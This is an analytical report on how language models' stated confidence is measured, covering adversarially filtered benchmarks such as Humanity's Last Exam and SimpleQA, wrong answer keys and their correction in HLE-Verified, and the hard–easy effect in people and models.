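Evidence can be clear but still insufficient to identify the answer. Suppose a question has four independent clues, and each fits one in 20 of 10,000 wrong candidates. On average, 25 wrong candidates fit any two clues, 1.25 fit any three, and 0.06 fit all four. An agent that picks at random among the candidates fitting two clues is right about 4% of the time. With three clues it is right 57% of the time, and with four, 97%. An agent that has confirmed three of the four clues may treat the search as nearly finished, but its confidence should be only about 57%. About half of LoHoSearch's questions are designed so that dropping any one of their three main clues leaves more than one possible answer.

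An agent's judgement of its evidence may also get worse once it has written an answer. *DualStake* (Xu, Liang et al., 2026) asked search agents for their confidence right after the last search and again after the answer. The earlier confidence had a lower ECE in all four models tested, even though the agent had the same documents both times. The model's internal state before answering was also a more accurate predictor of whether the answer would be right.

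Xu and colleagues then trained models to give both confidence statements, using a reward that adds the stated confidence for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. Confidence was limited to between 10% and 90%. Averaged over eight question sets, the training lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's ECE from 0.518 to 0.178 and raised its AUROC from 0.552 to 0.712, with almost no change in accuracy. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.578 to 0.801.

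The bet does not reward exact calibration, however. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward for stating confidence c is

$$p\,c-(1-p)\,c=(2p-1)\,c.$$

The expected reward is highest at a stated confidence of 90% whenever p, the agent's chance of being right, is above one half, and at 10% whenever p is below one half. An agent with a 60% chance of being right therefore gets a higher reward on average by stating 90% than by stating 60%. Temperature scaling, with no further training, reached an even lower average ECE of 0.151, but its AUROC was only 0.538.

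## How filtering questions against models changes measured calibration

Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and BrowseComp kept only questions that at least one model had failed. This practice, called adversarial filtering, can make a perfectly calibrated model look badly overconfident, because it removes right answers at every confidence level and leaves the wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, it could account for most of the calibration error of a model such as o1, but probably not all of it.

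### Fresh gambles and fixed failures

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions at 80% confidence and gets 800 right, so it is calibrated. A benchmark's makers keep the 200 questions it failed and ask them again. If each answer independently has an 80% chance of being right, the model gets about 160 of the 200 right and still looks calibrated. But if it knows 800 of the answers and has false beliefs about the other 200, it gets all 200 wrong again. Its confidence is still 80%, so its calibration error is 80 percentage points, although the model has not changed.

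Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. One way to model this (own derivation) is to give each question its own success rate p, the share of many attempts that the model would get right. Let p follow a Beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, with mean c (the stated confidence) and concentration s. If s is small, most success rates are close to 0 or 1, so the model fails mostly the same questions each time. If s is large, most are close to c, so which questions it fails is mostly due to chance. The correlation between two attempts at the same question is 1/(s + 1).

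Before filtering, the distribution is Beta(sc, s(1 − c)). By Bayes' rule, each failed attempt adds 1 to the second number, so questions that survive K failed attempts have an expected accuracy on the next attempt of

$$\frac{sc}{s+K}.$$

A looser filter keeps a question if at least one of the K attempts fails. The expected accuracy is then

$$\frac{c-\mathbb{E}[p^{K+1}]}{1-\mathbb{E}[p^{K}]}.$$

The denominator is the share of questions that survive filtering, and the numerator is the share that survive and that the model answers correctly when asked again. The table gives the model's accuracy on the surviving questions when it states 80% confidence on every question.

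| Concentration s | One attempt, which must fail (%) | Four attempts, all must fail (%) | Four attempts, at least one must fail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (fixed failures) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 16 | 5 | 27 |
| 1 | 40 | 16 | 52 |
| 4 | 64 | 40 | 69 |
| Very large (fresh gambles) | 80 | 80 | 80 |

With s = 1, a calibrated model is overconfident by 64 points if the filter keeps only questions that all four attempts got wrong, but by only 28 points if one wrong attempt is enough. Humanity's Last Exam used the stricter kind of rule for exact-match questions, keeping only those that every model on its panel got wrong, while SimpleQA required just one wrong answer out of four.

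Neither benchmark tested one model several times on the same question. Another model's failure can stand in for a repeated attempt only to the extent that both models find the same questions hard. This is a fair approximation for SimpleQA, where most of the four answers came from versions of GPT-4. On Humanity's Last Exam, six models from three developers attempted each text question. With s = 1, the accuracy left after filtering is 11% if all six models have the same success rate on each question, and 40% if the other models' failures give no information about a model's own success rate.

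### The forecaster's dilemma

Statisticians have described the same problem in weather and economic forecasting. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out that the public tends to judge forecasters after a disaster, which favors anyone who always predicts one. They simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1 and compared the best possible forecast with one that was always 2.5 too high. Over all outcomes, the best forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67, compared with 6.96 for the one that was too high. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the forecast that was too high had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

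*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by the forecast, never by the outcome, and suggests telling forecasters about this procedure so that they have no reason to exaggerate. A calibration curve groups answers by confidence, but this doesn't undo the filtering on a benchmark whose makers have already chosen the questions by outcome. Filtered benchmarks also create an incentive to exaggerate. If a benchmark contains only questions that a model is bound to get wrong, the model can get a calibration error of zero by stating 0% confidence every time.

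A storm happens once, but a language model answers a filtered question again when it takes the test. Filtering therefore distorts the model's measured calibration only to the extent that it gets the same questions wrong again.

### Why a good calibrated model loses less

The example in which the model is always 80% confident is close to the worst case. A model whose confidence varies with its chance of being right makes fewer errors when its confidence is high, so filtering leaves mostly questions it was already unsure about.

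In this hypothetical example (own calculation), a calibrated model answers 500 questions with 90% confidence, 300 with 50% and 200 with 10%, and it fails the same questions on every attempt.

| Stated confidence | Questions in the pool | Right | Wrong, and kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 620 | 380 |

The model's mean confidence on the 380 surviving questions is (50 × 0.9 + 150 × 0.5 + 180 × 0.1) / 380, or 36%. Its accuracy is zero, so its ECE is also 36 points, and its RMS error is 46. These errors are large for a model that was perfectly calibrated before filtering, but they are far below the 73 to 89 points of the early models on Humanity's Last Exam.

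A second model might get the same 620 questions right and state 62% on all 1,000. After filtering, its error is 62, while a third model that states 100% on its right answers and 0% on its wrong ones has an error of zero. All three models are perfectly calibrated on the full pool and differ only in discrimination, so calibration error on a filtered benchmark partly measures how well a model can tell which questions it will fail.

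### A ceiling on the confidence of a calibrated model

The share of questions that survive filtering limits how confident a calibrated model can be on them, on average. If a share R of the question pool survives and the model failed every surviving question, its mean confidence on those questions is at most 1 − R (own derivation).

To prove this, let r(c) be the share of the questions at confidence c that survive. A calibrated model fails a share 1 − c of them, and only failures survive, so r(c) ≤ 1 − c, which is the same as c ≤ 1 − r(c). The average of r(C) over the pool is R. Hence

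$$\mathbb{E}[C\mid\text{survives}]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[C\,r(C)]}{R}\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[(1-r(C))\,r(C)]}{R}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[r(C)^2]}{R}\le 1-R.$$

The last step holds because the average of a square is never less than the square of the average. In the example, R is 0.38 and the ceiling is 62%. The model with a constant confidence of 62% reaches the ceiling, and the one with varied confidence reaches only 36%.

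In practice a model gets some of the surviving questions right when it takes the test. Let a be its accuracy on them. Its wrong answers there make up a share R(1 − a) of the pool, so by the same argument their mean confidence is at most 1 − R(1 − a). Its right answers can have at most 100%. Together these limits give

$$\mathbb{E}[C\mid\text{survives}]\le 1-R(1-a)^2.$$

This version uses only the answers given in the test itself, so it covers models that were not used in the filtering and multiple-choice questions that one panel model had answered correctly.

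### What the ceiling says about Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues logged about 70,000 attempts and passed about 13,000 questions on to reviewers, so R, the share that survived filtering, is about 0.19. A model calibrated on the unfiltered pool could therefore average at most about 81% confidence on the surviving questions, or 84% after allowing for the 8% that o1 got right. o1's average stated confidence was 93%. o3-mini, which was not on the filtering panel, averaged 96% on the text-only questions, where the ceiling is 86% if the same share of them survived. On these figures, neither model can have been calibrated on the unfiltered pool.

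If o1 had stated 93% confidence on every question in the pool, it would have been calibrated only by failing 7% of the attempts. It failed nearly all of the 19% that survived the filter, so its overconfidence on the pool would have been roughly 12 points or more. The true figure was probably higher, because the 13,000 surviving questions exclude those that o1 failed but another panel model answered correctly.

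Still, o1's confidence exceeded its accuracy on the exam by 85 points, and 12 points is a small part of that gap. The ceiling shows that filtering did not produce the whole gap, but filtering may have produced most of it. A model that states 93% confidence on every question may be only moderately overconfident across a broad pool of questions but severely overconfident on the fifth that the filter keeps.

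Phan and colleagues give RMS errors but no mean confidence for the other panel models, and a similar argument limits the RMS error (own derivation). Suppose a share m of the questions at confidence c survive, and a share f survive and get a wrong answer in the test. The model's overconfidence on the survivors is f/m − (1 − c). Since f is at most 1 − c, this is at most f/m − f, which is at most 1 − m. Averaging the squares gives an RMS error of at most 1 − R, if R is no more than one half and the model is not underconfident at any level. The four panel models in the published results have errors between 83 and 89, all above the limit of 81. The margin is clear for GPT-4o (89) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (88). For Claude 3.5 Sonnet (84) and o1 (83), it is small enough that answers recorded as 100% by default could explain it, although o1's mean confidence points the same way.

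The same limit applies to SimpleQA, but Wei and colleagues describe its filter without reporting how many questions annotators abandoned. The limit can still be used to calculate the smallest share they would have had to abandon for filtering alone to explain a model's error. In Chhikara's test, GPT-4o had an ECE of 45 points on SimpleQA. A model that was calibrated on the draft questions could have an error that large only if annotators had abandoned at least 45% of them. That is possible, so filtering could in principle explain all of GPT-4o's error on SimpleQA.

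### Assumptions behind the ceiling

The 70,000 attempts on Humanity's Last Exam include rewritten versions of the same question. The proof still works if each version counts as a separate question and the model is calibrated over all of them together. Counting only distinct questions would shrink the pool and lower the ceiling, for instance to 63% with two attempts per question.

A more serious assumption is that the later review, in which reviewers and organizers cut the 13,000 questions to 2,500, was unrelated to o1's confidence. If they could have favored questions on which o1 was confidently wrong, the relevant share is 2,500 out of 70,000, and the ceiling rises to about 96%, above o1's 93%.

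However, that would have taken a strong preference. If o1 had been calibrated on the pool, it could have stated 93% confidence or more on at most about 4,300 of the 13,000 surviving failures (own calculation), and reviewers would have had to draw heavily on those. Their instructions suggest the opposite preference. The second-round rubric gave a low score to very basic questions that models got wrong, where confident failures seem most likely. First-round reviewers also had to check that the model's answer was wrong. Neither rubric mentions stated confidence.

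Errors in the answer key could have raised measured calibration error, because a confident right answer is then marked as a confident failure and the question passes the filter.

The ceiling also assumes that the model was calibrated on questions written to defeat it. Contributors competed for prizes, saw whether models failed, and could revise a question and try again. A model that is well calibrated on the questions people ordinarily ask could still be overconfident on these, unless it allowed for people having searched for its weak points. o1's 93% is therefore good evidence of overconfidence on hard expert questions, but little evidence of how well calibrated o1 is in everyday use.

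A model whose mean confidence is below its ceiling may still be miscalibrated on the pool. GPT-5's mean confidence on the exam was at most about 75%, below its ceiling of 90%, so this test cannot determine whether GPT-5 was miscalibrated on the pool.

### How fixed the failures are

The size of the filtering effect depends on how often a model that fails a question would fail it again. The best direct evidence would come from running models repeatedly on the whole question pool and recording their confidence each time, but the existing evidence is much more limited.

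The panel models' scores on the finished exam are in effect from a second attempt at the same questions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 3% to 5%, which is unsurprising because they took the exam at temperature 0, a setting at which a model gives nearly the same answer each time. o1 runs only at temperature 1, which lets its answers vary, and it still got just 8% right.

The Beta formula gives a rough estimate of s from this (own calculation). If o1 answered between 50% and 81% of the pool correctly, s is between 0.1 and 0.2 when only o1's own failure counts, and between 0.7 and 1.1 when all six models' failures count as o1's. Some of the 8% came from multiple-choice questions that the filter allowed one model to get right, so the true value of s may be lower. Most of o1's failures therefore seem to have been fixed (likely to recur on another attempt), at least as much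 as in the s = 1 row of the table above.

On SimpleQA, by contrast, Wei and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly and found that many vary between attempts, so a model that misses a question on one attempt may get it right on another. This variation and SimpleQA's looser filter suggest that filtering affects measured calibration less on SimpleQA than on Humanity's Last Exam.

Question-level data on later models add little. A database hosted at Stanford records right and wrong answers by 19 systems on 1,792 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Only 39% of the system-question pairs have an entry, an average of about seven systems per question. Accuracy ranges from zero for two systems to 52% for an ensemble of several models. Of six sample questions, three have a solve rate of zero, and the others have rates of 44%, 78% and 100%.

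These figures show that later systems can answer many of the questions the panel got wrong. The database does not list repeated runs, so the figures can't show whether a system would fail the same question again. It also contains no confidence scores. A solve rate of zero could also mean that the answer key is wrong or that only one system tried the question.

### Models that served as filters and models that did not

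If filtering had inflated only the panel models' errors, other models should have been better calibrated on the same questions. The table uses the text-only results because DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were tested only on the text questions.

| Model | On the filter panel | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error | Error as share of always-certain baseline (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.3 | 88 | 90% |
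| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.3 | 83 | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6 | 87 | 91% |
| o1 | yes | 7.8 | 84 | 91% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.2 | 89 | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6 | 82 | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | 8.5 | 73 | 80% |
| o3-mini (high) | no | 13.4 | 80 | 92% |

The panel models average 90% of the baseline and the others average 88%, but without DeepSeek-R1 the others are slightly worse than the panel. Later releases vary much more, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 92% and o3 at only 43%.

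Filtering questions against some models can also affect how models outside the filter score. Models learn from much of the same text and make many of the same mistakes, so a seventh model will often fail a question chosen because six others failed it.

Suppose two calibrated models each state 80% confidence on the same 1,000 questions and get 200 wrong, and the benchmark keeps only the questions the first model got wrong. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, the second model gets 40 of those 200 wrong and still looks calibrated. If it gets 100 wrong, it looks overconfident by 30 points. If it gets all 200 wrong, both models look overconfident by 80 points, entirely because of the filter. Similar calibration errors for models used in filtering and models that weren't are therefore consistent both with filtering having no effect and with it affecting all models about equally.

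Accuracy scores give some evidence that models share errors. Grok 2 was not on the panel, but it answered only 3.2% of the text-only questions correctly, a lower score than three of the four panel models in the table. But it may simply have been a weaker model, and ruling that out would require its results on the unfiltered pool.

Studies with more control over the filter find an effect shared across models and an extra penalty for the model used as the filter. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language datasets with each of 18 models in turn. Their algorithm trains simple classifiers on a model's internal representation of the questions and drops the questions the classifiers mostly get right. They then tested all 18 models on each filtered set.

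Stronger filter models generally made the sets harder for all models. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Nearly every model also fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none rose.

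Phang and colleagues found a similar penalty in ANLI, a dataset of questions that people wrote to fool a model. On its later rounds, most models scored at chance, but RoBERTa-Large, the model the writers had tried to fool, scored well below it. Random errors would not push a model below chance on a new attempt, so this suggests that RoBERTa-Large consistently gets the same questions wrong.

Filtering also favored questions on which human annotators disagreed about the right answer, and stronger filter models made this worse. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. They advise against measuring a dataset's difficulty with the model that filtered it.

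### Calibration on other adversarially built test sets

Failures that carry over between models are clearest in image recognition. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A from 7,500 photographs that two versions of a standard network, ResNet-50, had misclassified. The networks classified ten crops of each photograph, and one correct classification was enough to exclude it. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 (11%) remained. The researchers then removed repeated types of error and chose 80 by hand.

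A new ResNet-50, trained from scratch, still classified only 2.2% of the finished set correctly, although ordinary networks get at least 90% on normal pictures of the same objects. Among networks with other designs, DenseNet-121 scored 2.2% and VGG16 scored 2.6%. The best network tested, which had a quite different design, reached 28%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate human accuracy at about 90%, so most of the pictures could be classified.

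In *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models*, Orhan (2019) measured RMS calibration error on ImageNet-A for five networks that had not been used to filter the dataset. Confidence is again the probability the network assigns to its top category.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error | Error as share of always-certain baseline (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet | 10.2 | 54.5 | 61% |
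| Same design, first trained on about a billion Instagram images | 45.4 | 26.8 | 49% |
| Largest Instagram-trained network | 61.0 | 17.6 | 45% |

As on Humanity's Last Exam, the error falls mostly because accuracy rises. But a low score on a filtered test doesn't by itself force a model's error close to its baseline. The first network's error is 54.5 at 10% accuracy, while o3-mini's error on Humanity's Last Exam is 80 at 13% accuracy.

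Language models that choose among given options have done even better. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) trained four models on SWAG, where the task is to pick the most plausible continuation of a sentence from four options. They then tested the models on HellaSwag, a harder successor filtered against stronger models.

| Model | Accuracy on SWAG (%) | ECE on SWAG | Accuracy on HellaSwag (%) | ECE on HellaSwag |
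|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 82.5 | 1.8 | 41.7 | 11.9 |
| BERT | 79.4 | 2.5 | 34.5 | 12.6 |
| ESIM | 52.1 | 7.0 | 32.1 | 19.6 |
| Decomposable Attention | 46.8 | 6.0 | 32.5 | 40.4 |

From SWAG to HellaSwag, BERT's accuracy fell by 45 points, but its calibration error rose by only 10. Its mean confidence was at least 77% on SWAG and at most 47% on HellaSwag (own calculation), so it fell by at least 30 points, about two thirds as much as accuracy. By contrast, o1's confidence hardly fell between school mathematics and Humanity's Last Exam. ESIM and Decomposable Attention, two older and smaller models, had almost the same accuracy on HellaSwag, but one had twice the calibration error of the other.

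Desai and Durrett also tried label smoothing, which trains a model to put 90% rather than 100% on the right option. It cut RoBERTa's calibration error on HellaSwag from 11.9 to 2.1 but raised it on SWAG from 1.8 to 8.8. Lowering confidence in general improved measured calibration on the filtered set and worsened it on the easier one, the same pattern o3 showed on Humanity's Last Exam and school mathematics.

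## Wrong answer keys: Humanity's Last Exam before and after correction

A filter that keeps only the questions models fail also collects questions with wrong answer keys. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the filter keeps the question. A later model that gives the same correct answer at 95% confidence is then scored as confidently wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, correcting faulty questions lowered the calibration errors of seven recent models by 7 to 10 points, but errors of 32 to 63 points remained.

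### How filtering multiplies faults

Suppose 30 of 1,000 candidate questions (3%) have a wrong key, and a model gives the true answer to 80% of both the sound and the faulty questions. The model fails 194 of the 970 sound questions, and these pass the filter. It gives the true answer to 24 of the faulty questions and a wrong answer to the other 6. All 30 also pass, unless one of those 6 wrong answers matches the key. If none does, the benchmark has 224 questions, 30 of them faulty, so the fault rate has risen from 3% to 13%.

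A stronger model makes the problem worse, because it removes more of the sound questions and hardly any of the faulty ones (own calculation):

| Share of questions the model truly answers correctly (%) | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Fault rate after filtering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 485 | 30 | 6 |
| 80 | 194 | 30 | 13 |
| 90 | 97 | 30 | 24 |
| 95 | 49 | 30 | 38 |

For Humanity's Last Exam, about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed the filter, so filtering could multiply the share of wrong answer keys by at most 5.4. If 3% of the original keys were wrong, up to 16% of the keys in the filtered set could be wrong before reviewers removed any.

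Question writers had little reason to notice such mistakes. A writer who believed a wrong answer might take six models' disagreement with it as proof that the question was hard. The prizes went to questions that models failed. Reviewers could have caught the mistake, but Phan and colleagues did not expect them to check a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

The filter removes a faulty question when a model makes the same mistake as the writer and so matches the wrong key. The wrong keys that survive are mostly ones the models disagreed with, which is why correcting them tends to raise scores.

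Suppose the model in the example always states 80% confidence and repeats its answers on the 224 surviving questions. All of its answers are marked wrong, so its calibration error is 80 points. With corrected keys, 24 of them are right, which raises its accuracy to 11% and lowers its calibration error to 69 points. Most of the remaining error is there because the filter also removed questions the model got right.

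But if the makers had corrected the answer keys before filtering, those 24 questions would never have entered the benchmark, and the error would still be 80. Correcting the keys afterwards stops correct answers from being marked wrong, but it leaves some easier questions in the benchmark.

### What the audits counted

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, estimated that 29% (±3.7 points) of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that were likely wrong because they conflicted directly with peer-reviewed research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the company combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

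Biology, medicine and chemistry make up 18% of the exam, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. A fault rate of 29% in those subjects would mean faults in about 5% of the whole exam, not counting any faults in other subjects.

Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, responded with their own checks. They report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers across the exam and about 18% in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. When a single dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed, the rate on that subset rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's 29%. The rule for counting disputes may therefore explain much of the gap between 18% and 29%.

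If three experts each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound answer, at least one will reject it about 27% of the time, but a majority will do so only about 3% of the time. Counting a key as wrong whenever one expert rejects it can therefore greatly overstate the number of wrong keys, while requiring a majority can miss a mistake that only one specialist can spot. The percentage of keys rejected under either rule is not strictly an error rate.

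Wrong keys could explain only part of the early calibration errors. If 15.4% of the keys were wrong and GPT-4o had given the true answer to every one of those questions, correcting them would raise its accuracy from 2.7% to 18% and lower its calibration error from 89 to about 74. Even if FutureHouse's 29% rate of wrong keys applied to every subject, the calibration error would still be about 60.

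### How HLE-Verified corrected the exam

The audits counted disputed answers without measuring calibration on a corrected exam. In February 2026 researchers at Alibaba, some of them from the team that develops its Qwen models, published *HLE-Verified*, which did both. They sorted the 2,500 questions into three groups:

- 668 that they confirmed without changes
- 1,143 that they revised
- 689 whose validity they could not settle

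Outside experts first judged each question, its answer and its explanation. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. For faulty questions, two outside teams independently proposed repairs, models generated others, and in-house experts chose or combined them. The repairs covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Questions from fields where answers are harder to verify usually went into the uncertain group.

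Some of the original keys were wrong. One question described a complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the eye muscles, and asked where the damage was. The key gave the reticular formation, but the nerve's nucleus is in the midbrain, so the benchmark penalized any model that confidently and correctly answered "midbrain".

Other repairs depend on what the question meant. One asked about speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. If the same model plays both roles, how often should it accept its own proposals? The original key gave a rate below 1, because different hardware routines produce slightly different numbers. The revised answer is exactly 1, which follows from the acceptance rule

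$$r=\min\left(1,\frac{P_{\text{target}}(t)}{P_{\text{draft}}(t)}\right),$$

since the two probabilities are equal. That is right as theory, but an engineer running the test on real hardware could defend the original key.

The figure of 1,143 revisions overstates the number of questions whose marking was affected, because it includes questions where only the explanation needed repair. For GPT-5.2, correction raised accuracy by 9.95 points on all text-only questions and by 38.04 points on those with a changed question or answer. This implies, as a rough estimate, that about 26% of text-only questions, or about 560, had a changed question or answer (own calculation). The same calculation for four other models gives the same figure, which is still well above the makers' 15.4%. But some of the changes only fixed notation, so the original key was not necessarily wrong in those cases.

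### Calibration before and after

*HLE-Verified* ran each model five times on the text-only questions, using the exam's recommended prompt and calibration code. The table shows the seven models for which the paper lists calibration errors.

| Model | Accuracy, original → corrected (%) | RMS error, original → corrected | Error as share of always-certain baseline, original → corrected (own calculation) |
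|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 → 48.2 | 56 → 49 | 94% → 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 40 → 32 | 66% → 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 45 → 36 | 68% → 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 → 38.8 | 55 → 46 | 79% → 75% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 → 38.2 | 66 → 57 | 94% → 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 → 36.4 | 56 → 46 | 75% → 72% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 → 29.0 | 73 → 63 | 91% → 89% |

On average, accuracy rose by 9.0 points and calibration error fell by 8.9, as we would expect if the models gave much the same answers with the same confidence and more of those answers were now marked correct. Each model's calibration error fell by between an eighth and a fifth. The models' order barely changed, and Gemini 3 Pro remained about as close to its always-certain baseline as before.

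Averaged over the full set, the models' stated confidence hardly changed after the corrections. It rose by about 2 to 11 points on questions whose wording had been faulty, which suggests that some missing conditions and contradictions had lowered it. *HLE-Verified* proposes using low confidence to find faulty questions. This could help find bad wording but not wrong answer keys, because models aren't shown the key, so an error in it wouldn't lower their confidence.

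The fall was much larger on the questions whose wording or answer had changed:

| Model | Accuracy on changed questions, before → after (%) | RMS error on changed questions, before → after | Original accuracy on all other questions (%, own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0 → 48.9 | 74 → 45 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0 → 50.2 | 59 → 27 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4 → 52.5 | 63 → 28 | 40 |
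| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 → 48.2 | 70 → 39 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9 → 47.5 | 70 → 28 | 31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 8.3 → 43.1 | 83 → 47 | 24 |

GPT-5.2's calibration error on these questions fell from 63 to 28. But 28 is still weak, about the same as the random baseline at this accuracy. Lower errors here mainly reflect higher accuracy, as in most of the exam's other comparisons.

### Whether the repairs favor the models

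After correction, most of the models did better on the changed questions than on the others. Grok 4.1 answered 43% of the changed questions correctly, compared with about 24% of the rest. This could be a consequence of the filter, which let easy questions through only if their keys were wrong, so many of the repaired questions should be easier than the rest. Wrong keys that remain in the uncertain group may also lower the accuracy on the other questions.

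The repair process could have produced the same pattern. One prompt gave a model the question, the original answer and explanation, and earlier model responses, and asked for the correct answer. Another had a model choose among the proposed repairs or reject them all. The instructions were to leave an answer empty rather than guess, and human experts made the final decision. Still, an expert who sees that several models gave the same answer may be more likely to accept it, and a wrong answer accepted this way would raise the scores of other models that make the same mistake.

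If this had happened on one in five of the changed questions, it would affect about 5% of the exam. It could account for up to 5 points of the 9-point rise in accuracy, and for a similar share of the fall in calibration error. The published results cannot separate this bias from the effect of easier questions. To do that, experts who had not seen any model's answers would need to check a sample of the repairs.

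Some evidence suggests that when models agree with one another against an answer key, they tend to be right. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance tested 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Of 69 disputed questions, 63 had wrong keys, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases. Agreement is weaker evidence on Humanity's Last Exam because its filter selected questions that several models failed, which included questions where the models shared a misconception as well as questions with wrong keys.

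The large improvements on the changed questions are also not representative of the whole exam. The researchers picked these questions because they had found faults in them, and repeated failure by strong models was one of the signs that could prompt a closer look. For GPT-5.2, the fall from 45 to 36 on the full set better measures how much wrong keys contributed to its reported error.

Qwen's developers had an interest in the outcome, but their model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, gained no more than its rivals. Its calibration error fell by 9 points, about the average. Its original accuracies, 30.0% on the full set and 14.2% on the changed questions, are identical to those listed for Claude Opus 4.5, which may be a copying error. Qwen's gain on the full set is 8.92 points in the text but 8.20 in the table. This discrepancy is too small to affect the overall result.

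The correction may also be incomplete. The 689 uncertain questions make up 28% of the exam, and the accuracy figures suggest that the corrected full set still includes them. If resolving them raised accuracy as much as correcting the changed questions did, GPT-5.2's overall calibration error would fall by roughly another 11 points, to about 25, and Grok 4.1's would fall to about 53. Both estimates are generous, because the researchers found definite faults in the changed questions but were only unsure about the others. Calibration errors on the 668 confirmed questions would avoid this problem, but *HLE-Verified* does not give them.

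### HLE-Rolling and the noise ceiling

The exam's makers maintain their own corrected version, HLE-Rolling, which Phan and colleagues announced in their response to the FutureHouse audit. The Center for AI Safety released the latest update to HLE-Rolling on September 17, 2026, after a year of internal checks and feedback from outside experts. Scale Labs says researchers can move to HLE-Rolling when leading models reach the original exam's "noise ceiling", the score beyond which faulty questions prevent further progress.

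If 15.4% of the keys were wrong, a model that knew every true answer would score about 85%. If it also stated 100% confidence every time, its calibration error would be 15 points, although it had made no mistakes. The top model on the November 2026 leaderboard scores well below that, at 54.8%, but wrong keys would make up a larger share of its calibration error than they did for the first models tested. A correction of 7 to 10 points would remove about a tenth of GPT-4o's error of 89, but between 18% and 26% of the top model's error of 39.

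Scale Labs lists no calibration errors for HLE-Rolling, and the figures on its leaderboard are for the original exam. Calibration errors for HLE-Rolling would not isolate the effect of wrong keys, because the new version also replaces some easy questions with harder ones from a private set. The harder questions tend to offset the effect of the corrections, as with SimpleQA Verified. Measuring the effect of the corrections alone would require scoring the same models on the questions that both versions share.

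## The hard–easy effect in people and in language models

Even a benchmark with a perfect answer key and no filter would probably show more overconfidence on hard questions than on easy ones. Psychologists found this pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard–easy effect. Language models show it too, some strongly and some hardly at all. The effect helps explain why calibration error rises as accuracy falls, but an error of 70 to 90 points requires a model's confidence to barely change with difficulty.

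In the standard experiment with people, a participant answers a two-choice question, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and states a confidence between 50% (a guess) and 100%. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977) found that people were overconfident on question sets where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) lists the explanations psychologists offered for overconfidence, such as a habit of recalling only evidence that supports the chosen answer, or a wish to think well of oneself.

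### How noise produces the effect

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, showed that random error can produce patterns like the hard–easy effect without any bias in reasoning. In their model, a person's private judgement is perfectly calibrated, but the number they report is off by a random amount.

Suppose the reported confidence is 20 points too high half the time and 20 points too low the other half, but cannot go below 50% or above 100% (own example).

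| True chance of being right (%) | Report when the error is upward (%) | Report when the error is downward (%) | Mean report (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 (hard) | 75 | 50 | 62.5 | +7.5 |
| 75 (medium) | 95 | 55 | 75 | 0 |
| 95 (easy) | 100 | 75 | 87.5 | −7.5 |

The bottom of the 50% to 100% confidence scale cuts off downward errors on hard questions, and the top cuts off upward errors on easy ones. Overconfidence changes to underconfidence at 75%, the middle of the scale, where Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also observed the change.

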